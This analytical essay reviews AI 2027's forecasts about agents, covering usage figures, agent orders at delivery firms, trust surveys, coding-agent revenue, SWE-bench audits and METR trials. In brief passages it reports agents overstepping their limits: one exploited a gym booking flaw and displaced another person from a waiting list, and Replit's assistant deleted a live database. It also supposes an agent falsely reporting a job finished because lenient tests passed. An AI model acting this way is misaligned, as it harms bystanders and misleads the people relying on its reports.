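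### ChatGPT agent and Comet in 2025

The technology news site The Information reported that ChatGPT agent had about 4 million weekly users soon after its launch in July 2025 and fewer than 1 million some months later. The drop fits AI 2027's picture of a product that impresses at first and disappoints in use, although the numbers don't show why people stopped using it. Some may have run into the limit of 40 messages a month on the $20 plan, and others may have had only one or two errands to give it.

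People who did use browser agents mostly wanted help with work and study. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with the company's browser, Comet, and its built-in agent. Productivity tasks and learning or research accounted for 57% of requests to the agent. The two largest narrower categories, coursework and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. A shopping request may not end in a purchase, since the user may only want to compare prices. People in digital and other knowledge-intensive jobs were more likely to use the agent, so Comet's users were not representative of the public.

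### Muse's 10 million users

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Within a week it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, according to Xataka's *De unos 320 millones de viajes y pedidos de Uber*, a Spanish news story. Meta says that Muse has more than 10 million users and that many of them shop with it.

A download shows only that someone was curious enough to install the app. To order dinner with it, they also have to open it, connect an account, trust it with the order and remember to use it when they want a meal. "Users" is also vague, because it can mean everyone who has ever opened the app or only those who return each week. ChatGPT agent lost at least three quarters of its weekly users within months of its launch, and Muse was only about two months old when the press reported its figure.

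Still, 10 million is a lot of people for a new kind of product. It is more than twice ChatGPT agent's reported weekly peak, though a total and a weekly count aren't really comparable. But it is well under 1% of the billions of people who use Meta's other apps. Without a threshold for "widespread", Muse's 10 million could be called either a success or a small start.

### How many burritos did agents order?

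By late 2026, delivery companies had begun to count orders placed by agents, like the burrito order in AI 2027. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's chief financial officer, told analysts on 4 November that agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries that week (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*), so agents booked about 1.6 of every million.

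The total of 320 million is plausible, since Uber (2026) reports 4.06 billion trips for July to September, or about 309 million a week, and Halloween is a busy time. Some news stories misread the figure. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, for example, describes all 320 million as car rides, but they include food orders.

| Company | Period | Orders through outside agents | All orders |
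|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Uber Eats | Week of Halloween 2026 | 4 rides and about 500 deliveries | About 320 million |
| DoorDash | From the agents' launch to 29 October 2026 | "Maybe several hundred" | About 3 million a day in 2025 |
| Airbnb | Autumn 2026 | "A very non-material number" | Nearly 500,000 bookings a day |
| Shopify | July to September 2026 | Small, with no figure | $119 billion worth of goods |

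The DoorDash count is a running total, while Uber's covers one week. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, gave the DoorDash figure on the company's earnings call, and the German trade site etailment names Muse, Instinct and Fo among the agents involved. At 3 million deliveries a day, DoorDash would have delivered about 150 million orders between Muse's launch and the call. If "several hundred" means 500, agents placed roughly three of every million orders, or fewer if the count started before Muse's launch.

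Most Uber customers don't have a personal agent, so a rate for all customers understates how often people who have one use it to order. Uber had 215 million monthly customers, who placed an average of about 1.5 orders each in Halloween week. If only one in ten of Muse's 10 million users were Uber customers, and they ordered at the average rate, they would have placed about 1.5 million orders that week. All agents together placed 504, or about one for every 3,000 of those orders, so even people who had installed an agent almost always booked their rides and meals themselves.

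Shopify's software runs online shops for millions of merchants. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, said the volume of purchases completed by AI agents was still small, according to Observer's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke's $3.7 Billion Quarter Tests His A.I. Shopping Strategy* (2026). He also said that traffic from AI services had grown 2.6-fold in a year and orders 3.3-fold, but those orders include purchases by people who ask a chatbot for a good tent, follow its link to a shop and buy the tent themselves.

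He also said this was the first quarter in which Shopify saw "shoppers experimenting with delegated purchasing through personal agents", according to BetaKit's *Shopify posts $462-million USD net income*. Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Finkelstein had said only "about a dozen" merchants were using tools for agent shopping, because the AI companies had given so few of them access. By November, Shopify had opened its payment service, Shop Pay, to Muse and other outside agents.

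Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, was more enthusiastic. He told a podcast in late October that people were buying fairly expensive things through agents "with increasing frequency". He didn't say how often, and Shopify earns money when agents use its payment service. But if he is right, agents may do better with expensive purchases that need research than with cheap ones such as burritos.

### What the counts may miss

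An agent that uses the customer's own browser and login can look just like the customer. When Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, it alleged that Comet's agent had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Uber and DoorDash can most easily count agents that identify themselves or connect through an official interface, so their figures are probably too low.

Uber's count of agent orders would have to be far too low to change the result. Even if Uber had noticed only one agent order in a hundred, the true number for Halloween week would be about 50,000, less than 0.02% of the total.

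Many of Uber's customers also couldn't have ordered through an official connection. Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) notes that agents can book Uber rides only in certain markets, and that nobody had publicly confirmed that the main assistants could complete a booking in Mexico. OpenAI's Dots were available only to subscribers on expensive plans in some countries. The total of 320 million includes orders from everywhere Uber operates.

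The agents were also new. At Halloween, Muse was less than eight weeks old and Dots were about a month old. People who order the same pizza every Friday might need longer than that to change how they order it. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, called the traction "very limited" but also "very, very early".

DoorDash's orders from AI partners were already low when it reported its results in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). Newness doesn't explain this, because DoorDash had been one of Operator's launch partners in January 2025. Xu said it was because most AI companies had concentrated on business customers and coding tools. If that was the main obstacle, orders should have risen when agents for consumers arrived in September. By the end of October DoorDash had still received only several hundred orders from agents,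 though seven weeks is a short test.

Uber's figures leave out errands that don't involve ordering anything, such as canceling a subscription, returning a pair of shoes or answering a tax notice. This may be the most important omission, and most of the success stories that customers told journalists in 2026 were about such errands. The order counts show that people hardly used agents to buy rides and meals, but they are poor evidence of how much people used agents for paperwork.

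### Ordering by hand takes 90 seconds

Khosrowshahi's explanation was that ordering is already easy. He said customers take about 50 seconds to book a ride and 90 seconds to reorder a favorite meal. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who made a similar point about pizza. Instead of opening DoorDash, he would have to open his agent, tell it he wants pizza and give it a price limit, which seemed like more work.

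This explanation and AI 2027's unreliability are closely connected, because a short errand leaves little time to gain and a failure can cost far more than that. Suppose that it takes 35 seconds to tell an agent what to do and approve the result. If the agent fails, the customer spends five minutes sorting out the mess and then does the errand by hand. If T is the time the errand takes by hand, in seconds, the agent saves time on average only if its failure rate is below

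(T − 35) / (T + 300)

| Errand | Time by hand | Highest failure rate at which the agent saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ride | 50 seconds | 4% |
| Reordering a meal | 90 seconds | 14% |
| Comparing prices at four delivery services | 15 minutes | 72% |

The 35 seconds and the five minutes are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An agent has to be very dependable to be worth using to book a ride, since even a perfect one would save only 15 seconds, but a mediocre agent can be worth using for a tedious job. The models in Visa's shopping test failed 43% of their runs. An agent with that failure rate would waste the time of someone reordering last week's curry, but it could help someone comparing prices if its mistakes are easy to spot.

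AI 2027 was therefore right that unreliability would hold agents back, but better reliability brings little benefit in the example it gave. People will probably use agents for rides and repeat meals only if the agents offer help without being asked, for instance by offering to book a car when the calendar shows a flight landing at 10.

Use of the companies' own assistants also suggests that customers will accept AI for the tedious parts of an order. Uber Eats' Cart Assistance turns a photo of a handwritten grocery list into a full basket, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets were about twice the average size. This doesn't prove that the feature makes people buy more, since people with long lists have the most reason to use it. DoorDash's similar tool, Ask DoorDash, assembles a grocery basket in under two minutes. An assistant can save more time on groceries than on reordering a curry, because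 typing in 30 items one at a time takes much longer.

Since September 2026, DoorDash has also let customers order by texting an AI assistant. This is very close to AI 2027's "order me a burrito on DoorDash", except that DoorDash runs the assistant. These orders don't count as orders from outside agents, so the figure of several hundred understates how many DoorDash customers have ordered through some form of AI.

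### Choosing a holiday is part of the fun

Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Airbnb also gets very few bookings from agents, even though a holiday takes hours to plan. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told analysts that 80% of travelers say they like researching their trips. They want to look at photos, compare homes and decide with the people they are traveling with. He thought agents were good at simple, routine tasks but that travel was different.

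In a popular Reddit comment quoted by TechRadar, a user made a similar point about food, writing that thinking about what to eat is fun and that few people want to become "hyper-efficient at having fun".

Chesky has a reason to say this, since Airbnb would rather have guests plan their trips in its own app than in Meta's. Airbnb intends to start releasing its own travel agent in early 2027, and he wants it to help guests plan the entire trip, so he presumably doesn't think people dislike all help with planning. People who enjoy looking at beach houses may still be glad to have someone else check the cancellation terms or fill in the booking form. Enjoyment is a good explanation for why people choose a house themselves, but it doesn't explain well why they also do these other tasks themselves.

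### Which shops let agents in?

Amazon blocked Muse, citing security. Walmart allows personal agents, hoping to win business from competitors, according to etailment. United Airlines is banning bots from booking flights, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TechRadar.

Security is a real concern, because a shop can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief who has the customer's password. But shops also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Xataka points out that an agent doesn't see the advertisements and special offers that prompt unplanned purchases. An agent sent to buy milk won't add chocolate, as a person walking through a supermarket might. Amazon has more to lose from this than a smaller shop that hopes agents will bring it new customers.

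Uber and DoorDash have chosen to cooperate. According to etailment, Khosrowshahi said all the large AI companies were in talks with Uber and he expected agents to increase demand. He counted about eight major assistants and thought there could soon be more than ten. Xu said DoorDash didn't want to fight the technology and saw a chance to advertise inside the assistants. Such ads might replace some of the advertising income that shops lose when customers stop looking at their pages, but they would also give the agent's maker a reason to favor whoever pays.

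Blocking matters a lot to someone who does most of their shopping on Amazon. It may also put people off agents in general, since an assistant that can't shop at the largest online store is less useful overall. But it can't directly explain the results at Uber, DoorDash and Shopify, because all three were willing to take orders from agents and still got very few.

### Do people trust agents with their money?

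People who sell to consumers often say trust is the problem. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which makes customer-service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers want to know where, how and why an agent will use their card details before sharing them. Some stories about agents give people good reason to be careful. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system, removed the person at the top of the waiting list and put its user there.

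Three companies published surveys in late 2026 on how people felt about using personal agents and letting them buy things. SEON sells fraud prevention and Okta sells login and identity systems, so both benefit if businesses worry about agents. Conjointly, a market research firm, asked its questions as part of a regular survey. The results appear in Bacudo (2026), *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*; Laguilles (2026), *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*; and Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*.

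| Sponsor | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEON | 2,026 American adults | They use an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task | 68% |
| SEON | The same | They are uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they requested | 50% |
| Conjointly | 1,442 Australian adults | They would consider using a personal AI agent | 26% |
| Conjointly | 1,385 American adults | They would consider using a personal AI agent | 32% |
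| Conjointly | 1,442 Australian adults | They would let an agent make a purchase without approval | 7% |
| Okta | North American consumers | They are ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and minor decisions | 37% |

SEON found that 68% of American adults use an agent every week, while Conjointly found that only 26% of people would consider using one. The difference between the countries surveyed explains little of this gap, because Conjointly's figure for American adults was 32%, still 36 points below SEON's. SEON's figure is higher even though its question was more demanding, since anyone who uses an agent every week would surely consider using one.

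The surveys most likely differ because their respondents had different products in mind. Many people in SEON's survey probably counted a chatbot such as ChatGPT as an AI agent, and asking it for a recipe as a "personal task". Conjointly asked about a "personal AI agent" and about letting it carry out particular jobs, which suggests something like Muse. User numbers support this explanation. If 68% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States used agents, that would be more than 180 million people, but Meta claimed just over 10 million users for Muse, the personal agent with the most publicity. SEON's 68% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people use agents in the sense that AI 2027 meant.

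SEON's question about credit cards is more useful because it describes what the agent would do. Half of the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying for something they had asked it to buy, including 65% of baby boomers and 34% of millennials. Only 15% of all respondents said they would share financial information with an agent. These answers are not quite consistent, since an agent usually needs some financial information to pay by card, but respondents may have taken "financial information" to mean bank statements.

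Distrust on this scale still can't explain why agents place so few orders. If half of Uber's customers refuse to let an agent pay, agents should still place half as many orders as they would otherwise. Even the 7% of Australians who would let an agent buy something without asking are far more than one or two in a million. Uber also usually has a customer's card on file, so an agent that connects to the account may never need to see the card number. Distrust probably does more to keep people from connecting an agent to their email or bank, where it could do most of the useful paperwork.

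### Small purchases without approval

A footnote in AI 2027 predicted that people would be reluctant at first to let agents make small purchases, but would come to accept it over the next few years. The surveys clearly support the prediction of early reluctance. In Conjointly's survey, half of the Australians and 40% of the Americans would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking with them first.

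| Activity without prior approval | Australians who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Reserve a table at a restaurant | 17% |
| Book flights or a holiday | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |

Tasks mostly rank higher when a mistake would do less harm. Nobody loses money if an agent puts the wrong cheese on a shopping list, and a customer can cancel a restaurant booking. The high rank of bill negotiation is more surprising, because an agent could lose the customer money by accepting a worse contract. Perhaps people rank it so high because they hate doing it themselves, which would fit the argument that agents are most useful for long, unpleasant errands.

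None of these questions tests the second half of the footnote directly. Conjointly asked about "a purchase", which could be of any size, and SEON asked about a purchase that the user had requested. Someone who refuses both might still let an agent reorder coffee for $5. Each survey also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether trust is rising. And in November 2026 people had little chance to form the habit, since ChatGPT Wallet required approval for every payment, however small. If OpenAI introduces the spending limits it has planned, the share of users who turn them on will be much better evidence than a survey.

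The change that AI 2027 predicted had not happened by the end of 2026, but the footnote's deadline had not passed. Age differences in Conjointly's survey give some reason to expect change, since 38% of Australians under 30 would consider a personal agent, compared with 12% of those over 55. But young people are often keener on new technology, and these figures don't show that they would let an agent spend their money unsupervised.

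The footnote's explanation that trust follows from reliability looks incomplete. The surveys suggest that people care at least as much about what happens after a mistake. Okta found that more than half of North Americans were willing to let an AI tool act for most of the purposes it listed, provided they could approve or undo the action. When SEON asked what would increase trust, half of respondents chose human support if something went wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Among those with an opinion on who should be responsible for a fraudulent purchase by an agent, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves.

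A refund guarantee could therefore make small unsupervised purchases normal before agents are very reliable. If an agent gets one in 20 $10 orders wrong, full refunds cost the agent's maker an average of 50 cents per order, and the customer loses only some time. That may be too expensive on a burrito order, but it would be affordable at an error rate of one in 200. In SEON's survey, 23% of people said nothing would increase their trust, so a guarantee would not persuade everyone.

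## How far did coding and research agents get?

AI 2027 predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users while specialised coding and research agents began to transform their professions "out of public focus". The prediction was right about coding agents, which were earning Anthropic billions of dollars a year by early 2026, but there is much less evidence on research agents.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

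Django, a free toolkit for building websites, once had a small fault in its login code. If a login request came without a username, Django still searched its database for a matching user. The fault later became a problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses it as an example. If a programmer gave it to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the work would go roughly like this:

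1. The agent receives a description of the fault and access to the repository, which holds the project's code and its history.
2. It searches the repository for the code that handles logins, then reads that file and any others that depend on it.
3. It makes a plan, which here is to stop before the database search if the username or password is missing.
4. It adds two lines of code that do this.
5. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the result with the correct one. It may also write a new test that tries to log in without a username and counts the database searches.
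6. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again.
7. Once the tests pass, it shows its changes to the programmer, who accepts them, rejects them or asks for something different.

A personal agent works in a similar loop, but it has no equivalent of step 5. Some tests for a bug fix fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. Others, called regression tests, pass before the change and should still pass afterwards. They would catch a fix that stopped the useless database searches by locking everyone out.

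A failed test is an explicit error, and the agents in *ASIWorld* usually recovered from explicit errors. The agent can also easily run the tests dozens of times, and the programmer can restore the old code if the result is bad.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on the same distinction. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI models will complete half of the software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, even when those tasks would take a person years. Such tasks are only part of what programmers do.

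Tests also check only what somebody thought to test. A program can pass all of them and still be insecure, hard to maintain or different from what the customer wanted. A passing test would not have stopped Replit's assistant from deleting a live database either. So the programmer's review in step 7 still matters.

### Who pays for coding agents?

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. The best measure of its growth is its run rate, which projects current sales over a full year.

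| Date | Claude Code's run rate |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over $200 million |
| September 2025 | Over $500 million |
| December 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |

All four figures come from Anthropic. The first appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025), the second in the AI Futures Project's review of its predictions, and the third in a Russian news story, vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic published the fourth when it announced a new funding round. Even if the company chose flattering moments to publish, a roughly twelvefold rise in seven months is far beyond anything a personal agent achieved in 2025.

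In December, vc.ru listed companies outside the technology industry among Claude Code's users, including the cosmetics company L'Oréal and the accounting firm KPMG, along with Netflix, Spotify and Salesforce. By February, businesses accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue, and business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. This supports AI 2027's claim that many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work, at least for programming.

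Anthropic's total revenue is a less direct measure. Its run rate was $14 billion in February 2026, of which Claude Code brought in about 18%. CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that the total had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and links the company's growth to Claude Code's popularity with developers. If Claude Code had kept its share, its run rate would have been almost $12 billion by then, but the share may well have changed.

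Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second (up 147%) and $16.8 billion in the third (up 45%). The article raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. The spending limits that Uber and other employers introduced may have contributed to the slowdown. But 45% in three months is still very fast growth, and one slower quarter can't show that most programmers who want an agent already have one.

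Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, grew even earlier. The Decoder reports that its annualized revenue rose tenfold between November 2024 and June 2025, to $500 million. Cursor also runs on Anthropic's models, so part of what its customers pay goes to Anthropic, and adding the two companies' sales would count that money twice. Codex revenue is harder to isolate because OpenAI includes the agent in ChatGPT subscriptions.

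AI 2027's phrase "out of public focus" fits coding agents in 2025 reasonably well, although investors had noticed them. In July 2025, The Decoder reported interest in a funding round that would value Anthropic at more than $100 billion, and attributed much of the company's momentum to Claude Code. The general public seems to have paid less attention. In a survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, forecasters predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025. The median forecast was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. This is a crude measure of attention, since a person can follow AI closely and still think another problem is more important.

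### How much code do agents write?

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a filing for the company's planned stock market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing AI work and less time writing code line by line. This is close to what AI 2027 meant by agents that function more like employees.

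Such percentages need careful interpretation because they measure the volume of code. The filing also reports that the average engineer at Anthropic contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Hardly anyone would claim that each engineer did 45 times as much useful work. Code now takes less effort to write, so people produce more of it, including experiments they soon throw away and long solutions where a short one would do. If engineers wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, a 45-fold increase would put Claude's share at about 98% by volume, but that figure wouldn't measure how many of the important decisions Claude made.

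Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff know the product well, have strong reasons to use it and don't pay the retail price. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, its internal use of Claude since April 2026 would have cost more than its payroll, excluding stock, which few other firms could afford. Uber, where most engineers came to use Claude Code, is probably more representative of large technology companies.

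The best available figure for code outside these companies comes from GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share their work. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an outside analysis which estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits worldwide, twice the share of a month earlier. A commit is a saved batch of changes, anything from one corrected typo to a whole new feature. The estimate leaves out Codex, Cursor and other agents, as well as private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code. It also misses commits that carry no sign of the agent that wrote them. These omissions suggest that the share for all coding agents was higher than 4%. However, Anthropic chose which estimate to publicise and did not name the analyst.

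Even so, 4% is one commit in 25, whereas eight months later outside agents placed fewer than two in every million orders at Uber. Commits and orders are not comparable units, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

### Did programmers give instructions through Slack?

AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams, as Devin already did when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project conceded in early 2026 that there had not been "an especially large amount of usage" in either program during 2025. It argued that the prediction was still correct in spirit because people were letting agents work more independently.

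A programmer who runs an agent next to the code can watch which files it opens and stop it when it goes wrong. Chat messages work better for jobs that people can hand over completely, but the agents of 2025 often needed closer supervision. The usefulness of chat therefore depended on how reliable the agents were, and AI 2027 expected the agents of 2025 to be unreliable.

By autumn 2026, the large companies' products matched the predicted detail more closely, since OpenAI's Dots accept requests in both programs. This shows that OpenAI expected demand for the feature, but it doesn't show how many programmers work this way.

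### Did coding agents reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified?

AI 2027 forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score its team counts for that period is Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. Even by the end of 2025, the record was about 81%.

The test has 500 problems, including the Django login fault, from 12 open-source Python projects. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. The model gets the original report of the fault and the code as it was before the repair. It doesn't see the tests that grade its work, and it passes a problem only if all of them succeed.

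The size of the miss is clear, but people disagree about how much progress the forecast had called for. The AI Futures Project gives the starting score as 72%, probably because OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* starts from 65%, the best result on the test's public leaderboard when the scenario came out. A commenter on that post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 62% with one attempt per problem but 70.3% when it could make several attempts in parallel and submit the best. The choice makes a large difference:

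| Starting score | Score by the end of August 2025 | Share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the AI Futures Project's figure | 74.5% | 19% |
| 65%, the public leaderboard | 74.5% | 48% |
| 62.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 74.5% | 54% |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts | 80.2%, Claude Sonnet 4, several attempts | 67% |

The 72% figure is the least favorable to AI 2027, so its team can hardly have picked it to flatter the scenario. But the rows for the two Claude models probably give a better idea of the pace, because each compares models from the same company under similar conditions. By that measure, agents made between half and two thirds of the progress that AI 2027 had predicted. The exact deadline matters less. One of the scenario's co-authors replied to the post that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, and admitted that the text never made this clear.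 GPT-5, released that month, scored 74.9%, only two problems better than Opus 4.1.

The forecast had looked sensible in the spring. Another comment lists the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. That is a gain of about 3.5 points a month, and a straight line through those scores reaches 83% by the end of August. AI 2027 had said that it mostly extended straight lines for 2025 and 2026. But between August 2025 and February 2026, the record rose by only about one point a month.

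Other forecasters also predicted too high a score. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median prediction of 421 people for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%. Some reasoned that AI companies were training their models specifically to do well on this test, which Anthropic often listed first in its announcements. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down to 80%, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

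### What OpenAI found in the test

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much higher error rate from an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

Most of those faults were in the grading tests. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The grading test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions, so an agent that writes a correct function under another name fails. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The instructions describe only one of them, but the tests check all three.

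An agent that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, below the 85% forecast. To reach 85%, it would also have to pass at least seven problems that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. But faulty tests explain little of the shortfall in summer 2025, because Opus 4.1 solved about 372 problems and so failed at least 45 sound ones.

The audit also found a flaw that raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in the text on which companies train their models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for the Django login fault from a fragment of the fault's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a programmer's comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem from its ID number alone.

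This probably affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized a setting from the release notes for a later version of Django. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record rose between August 2025 and February 2026. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but it is unclear how much of that rise reflects better programming.

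OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other companies to do the same. It had a possible motive to criticize the test, since a model from its rival Anthropic held the record. But the criticism is credible because OpenAI had produced this edition of the test and its examples include its own model's failings.

Its suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has longer tasks. The best score on its public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation, which had lasted only a few months. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the best models must have passed some broken ones. They could have done so because some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes.

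So although the forecast was wrong, the miss is a poor measure of how useful coding agents were. They scored ten points below AI 2027's forecast but became some of the fastest-growing software products. Computer-use agents came close to the scenario's forecast on OSWorld but still found few users. In this part of the scenario, the description of how people would use agents was more accurate than the forecasts of test scores.

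### Research agents

A research agent works with a search engine and a web browser instead of a coding agent's repository. Suppose a user asks which electric cars can tow a small caravan. The agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, opens the promising pages and notes what it finds. It then searches again to fill gaps or settle contradictions, and writes a report with links to its sources. This can take up to half an hour, as it already could when AI 2027 came out.

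The scenario made the larger claim that these agents were beginning to transform their professions. The AI Futures Project rated the passage on coding and research agents "fairly accurate", but it cited figures only for Claude Code's revenue and growth in use. Those figures don't cover market analysts, lawyers or scientists. People do use agents to look things up, and learning and research were among the most common requests to Perplexity's browser agent in 2025. But such requests can be as simple as a student asking about an essay topic, so they don't show that agents were transforming a profession.

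A research agent also has no tests to run, so no error message appears if it misreads a table or relies on last year's prices. A wrong report does less harm than a wrong purchase, and the reader can follow links to see where claims came from, but checking every claim may take as long as doing the research. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real difficulty, since the agents they tested hardly became more reliable on web and file tasks in two years.

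OpenAI's second audit includes a useful comparison between agents and human experts, although the agents investigated code rather than the web. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Agents based on Codex then examined each task several times, and could read the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task.

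OpenAI reports that the agents and the researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. If the engineers' list includes all 200, the agents' review caught about 80% of the broken tasks the engineers found. That could save an expert a lot of searching, but it would be a poor basis for declaring the remaining tasks sound.

The agents' review was weakest at catching tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%. In everyday programming, an agent with this weakness could finish half of a job, see every test pass and report that the job is done.

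## Do agents save time and money at work?

AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would sometimes save "hours or even days", and that many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work. Both claims were probably true by 2026. But the amount of finished software has increased much less than coding speed, and most companies can't yet show higher profits.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

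AI tools seem to have made some expert programmers slower in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR of 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Participants were paid $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

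One task was to repair a function that splits text into sentences. The function counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer expected the repair to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. Because of the coin flip, the programmer had to work without AI, and the repair took 24 minutes.

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

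Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why they felt faster.

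The trial covered only 16 people, all experts on old projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues caution that a programmer who starts a small project or works on unfamiliar code could still gain a lot. They had also asked for tasks of two hours at most, so the programmers had to split up longer ones, and the trial could hardly have recorded a saving of a day. The trial is good evidence that AI did not speed up every programmer in early 2025, but it barely tests the claim that agents "sometimes" save hours or days.

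### The trial that programmers didn't want to join

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Programmers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
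| 47 new people | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers its data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

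One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Leaving out even a few of these can hide most of the benefit. For example, a programmer might have nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial would show no saving.

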